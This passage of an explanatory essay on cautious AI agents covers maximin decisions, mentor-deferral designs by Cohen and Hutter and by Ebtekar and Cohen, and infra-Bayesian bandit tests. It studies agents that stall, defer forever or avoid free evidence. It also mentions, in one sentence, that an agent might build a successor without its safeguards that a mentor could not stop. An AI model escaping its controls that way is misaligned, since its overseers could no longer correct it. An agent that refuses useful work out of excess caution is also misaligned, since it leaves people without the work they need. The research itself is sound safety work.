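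Taylor's agent chooses a plan for every possible signal before it sees one. If it instead waited for the signal and then applied maximin, it would pick the compromise whatever the signal was, because the signal can be wrong and both reward functions would still be possible.

Recalculating can even make free evidence harmful. Suppose a fair coin has already determined whether an action will gain 3 or lose 1, so the expected gain is 1. A stranger who knows the result offers to report it, but the agent doesn't know whether the stranger always lies or always tells the truth. A report of "gain" might be a lie, and a report of "loss" might be true, so the worst-case value of acting is −1 after either report. The agent therefore does nothing and loses the expected gain of 1. It would have given up as much as 1 to avoid hearing the report.

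*When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) distinguishes global minimax, which picks a whole plan in advance, from local minimax, which picks an action after the evidence arrives. It notes that a local minimax agent would pay to avoid information, and describes both global minimax and ignoring the information as better rules. In the example, a global minimax agent can commit to ignoring the stranger and keep its expected gain of 1.

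An agent with precise probabilities never has this problem. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence is always worth having for an agent that maximizes expected value. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that his theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision rules for them. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes an exception, a class of belief sets for which a more informative experiment is always at least as valuable as a less informative one, even though the agent chooses by worst case after seeing the data.

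Committing to a plan in advance avoids harm from the evidence but doesn't restart a stalled agent. Under $r_4$, the best such plan is still to do nothing. To act again, the agent needs evidence it can get without risking a loss, or someone else has to take the risk.

### Learning from a mentor

Cohen and Hutter let a mentor take the actions that their pessimistic agent won't try. The agent plans for the worst case across its most likely models, keeping just enough of them for their combined probability to exceed $\beta$. If four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, the agent keeps three when $\beta$ is 0.95 and all four when it is 0.99.

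At each step, the agent also decides whether to defer to the mentor. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. The agent defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. If the mentor's value is 0.7, the agent's is 0.3, and the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent defers with probability 20%. It always defers if its own worst-case value is 0.

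Suppose nobody has ever put the owner's favorite mug in the dishwasher, and one of the agent's models predicts that doing so would make all rewards zero forever. The agent won't put the mug in the dishwasher while it keeps this model. If the mentor does so and the rewards continue as usual, the prediction was false and the agent discards the model. The agent is then free to put the mug in the dishwasher itself.

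Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring approaches zero. The proof assumes that the agent's models include the true world and the mentor's policy, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The safety guarantee described earlier still holds. With high probability, the agent won't cause an event that has never happened before, though the mentor may.

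The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, with a reward of 1 for "heads" and ½ for "tails." The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever the value of $\beta$.

None of these results shows how long the learning takes. Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting, and that it wasn't clear how useful such an agent would be at a safe level of pessimism. In a comment on Cohen and Hutter's design, the AI researcher Rohin Shah said that such an agent might end up always deferring. The theorem rules out permanent deferral in the limit, but it would still allow the agent to stall for a century.

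### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives a rate of learning as well as a safety guarantee. Its agent maximizes expected reward instead of using maximin. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models also allow for a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. Once the agent has learned to expect rewards near 1, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new.

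Values are on a scale where a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. If the agent thinks there is a probability $q$ that every reward from now on will be $-L$, the most it can expect is

$$(1-q)\cdot 1+q\cdot(-L)=1-(L+1)q$$

A mentor takes over whenever the agent's best expected value is −1 or lower. This must happen once the risk $q$ reaches $2/(L+1)$, which is 0.2% if $L$ is 999. Even at a risk of 0.1%, a new plan is worth at most 0, so an agent that expects 0.9 from its usual behavior rejects it.

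Mentors also take over at random, so that the agent can see what they would do in situations it doesn't consider risky. Such a period starts with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, which is 1 in 10 at step 1,000 and 1 in 100 at step one million. The periods slowly get longer, but with a discount factor of 0.9, the mentors' share of steps still falls from nearly a fifth around step one million to about 3% around step one billion.

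The capability theorem assumes that the true environment has a positive prior probability and never produces a negative reward. Under these assumptions, the expected number of steps, among the first $T$, at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$ for any positive $\epsilon$, so the share of such steps approaches zero. The comparison leaves out mentors whose chance of selection is negligible.

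The safety theorem assumes that the agent's prior covers every computable environment. It measures how novel a moment is by the probability that a random program, reading the history so far, halts at exactly that point. If this probability is at least $C/(L+1)$, for some constant $C$, a mentor takes over. It follows that the agent never causes an event before a mentor does if

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C'}$$

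where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event, and $C'$ is another constant. Each extra bit doubles the $L$ that designers need.

A larger $L$ also means more deferring. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps on which the agent defers for safety is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

where $w_\mu$ is the prior probability of the true environment. If it takes 100 bits to describe that environment, $w_\mu$ is $2^{-100}$. With $L$ at 999 and $\gamma$ at 0.9, the limit is about 690,000 steps. A real household would take far more than 100 bits to describe, and the limit rises in proportion.

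These guarantees apply to an ideal agent that no computer can run, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments are still needed to show whether designers can balance safety and usefulness. The agent also treats good and bad novelty alike. It may never achieve a result that requires more skill than any mentor has, because no mentor will achieve it first.

### When the mentor is absent, slow or wrong

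If no mentor answers, a stalled agent has to take the null action. It also stops seeing the demonstrations that could end the stall. The designers then need evidence that doing nothing is safe for as long as the mentor is away.

A slow mentor has a similar effect. If a person took ten seconds over each of those 690,000 steps, the work would take about 48 forty-hour weeks. The 690,000 is an upper limit on an average, so the real number could be much lower. But the agent can't always wait for the mentor, since a car in traffic may need a decision within a second.

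A mentor who makes mistakes can teach them to the agent, because both safety guarantees allow the agent to repeat what a mentor has already done. If the mentor once leaves a pan unattended on the stove and nothing bad happens, the agent may learn that this is acceptable. A cautious but unskilled mentor does less harm, but the performance theorems then guarantee only that the agent will do as well as that mentor.

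Mentors don't have to recognize every dangerous action, as long as they avoid taking any. Avoiding them can still be hard when a mentor takes over halfway through a task. For example, someone who would never have started a grease fire may not know how to put one out. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that each mentor inherits the results of earlier actions, and that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

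Both designs also let the agent observe its rewards as numbers. When the mentor uses the dishwasher, the next reward shows whether the disastrous model was right. An agent that never sees the correct reward learns less from a demonstration. It sees that the mentor puts mugs in the dishwasher, but must make assumptions about the mentor to infer that this is good.

### What a worst-case agent learned in bandit tests

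*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested when a worst-case agent learns. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decisions, the agent averages over the hypotheses to which it can assign probabilities and plans for the worst case over the rest.

In one test, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. The first arm's chance of giving 1 is between 30% and 70%, and the second's is between 40% and 80%. An unknown, possibly hostile mechanism sets both chances anew at every step. The agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It doesn't switch even if the first arm keeps giving more, because the mechanism could lower that arm's chance once the agent switches. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, since past results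 don't reliably predict the next step.

In another test, the chances stay fixed. One arm pays 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent has to find out which is which. The world may also be risky, in which case the better-paying arm sometimes costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent uses probabilities for which arm pays better, but plans for the worst case over whether the world is safe or risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that use probabilities for both:

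| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the option with the highest expected reward. In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's.

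In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds an average of 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 equals 99 such pulls. The largest regrets in the results are consistent with runs of 100 pulls. In a typical safe run, then, the agent seems to have learned almost at once which arm gave the higher average reward, a question to which it had assigned probabilities. It seems to have avoided that arm from then on in case it was a trap, because it hadn't learned that the world was safe.

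A minimax regret agent also learns less from a hostile source than from a fixed one. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) studies an agent whose data may come from the least helpful source possible. Its worst-case regret stays above zero even with unlimited data. If the source is fixed and at least slightly informative, the agent eventually learns the truth, but its error after $n$ observations shrinks in proportion to $e^{-C\sqrt n}$, while an agent that knew how the data arose could achieve a rate like $e^{-Cn}$. Cutting the error from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 takes the informed agent about twice as much data and the cautious agent about four times as much.

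### Removing the hypotheses that block action

A stalled agent can act again if trusted evidence removes the candidates that make N the best choice. Suppose the household robot initially considers $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_4$ equally likely. The designers ask the owner three times whether tidying up is welcome. Each time, the owner has a 90% chance of saying yes if $r_1$ or $r_2$ is correct, and a 10% chance if $r_4$ is correct. After three independent yeses, the probability of $r_4$ is about 1 in 1,500. If the designers have told the robot to drop candidates with a probability below 1 in 1,000, only $r_1$ and $r_2$ remain, and B is the maximin choice.

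A robot using maximin alone would not have chosen this procedure. Under $r_4$, the owner says yes three times with probability 0.001, and the robot then causes a harm of 1. The procedure's expected value under $r_4$ is therefore −0.001, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Designers who want the robot to act again have to accept that small risk. They should also supply the answers without waiting for the robot to ask, because a robot that foresaw the loss under $r_4$ would prefer not to hear them.

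The cutoff works only if the agent's initial beliefs have some limits. Philosophers have found that an agent whose set of prior probabilities is too wide may learn nothing, a problem Vallinder examines in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. If the prior for $r_4$ could be anything between 0 and 1, then so can its probability after three yeses. For example, a prior of 99.9999% falls only to 99.93%. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) proves that under two standard rules for updating such sets, an agent with no prior information learns nothing, however strong the evidence. If the designers rule out priors above 99%, six yeses in a row are enough to drop $r_4$.

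To remove a candidate, the evidence must also be unlikely under that candidate. The owner's answers help only if the designers assume that people who say yes usually mean it. If the set includes a candidate under which the owner dislikes tidying but always says the opposite, three yeses count in favor of that candidate.

Cohen and Hutter's model in which all rewards stop after a kitchen fire is also hard to remove, because only a fire could disprove it. Designers can leave that model in place permanently, because it stops the robot from starting fires but still lets it carry mugs. A candidate that rules out every action is a more serious problem. If neither a person's answers nor a mentor's demonstrations can safely provide evidence against it, the robot will stay stalled until the designers use their own judgment to remove it.
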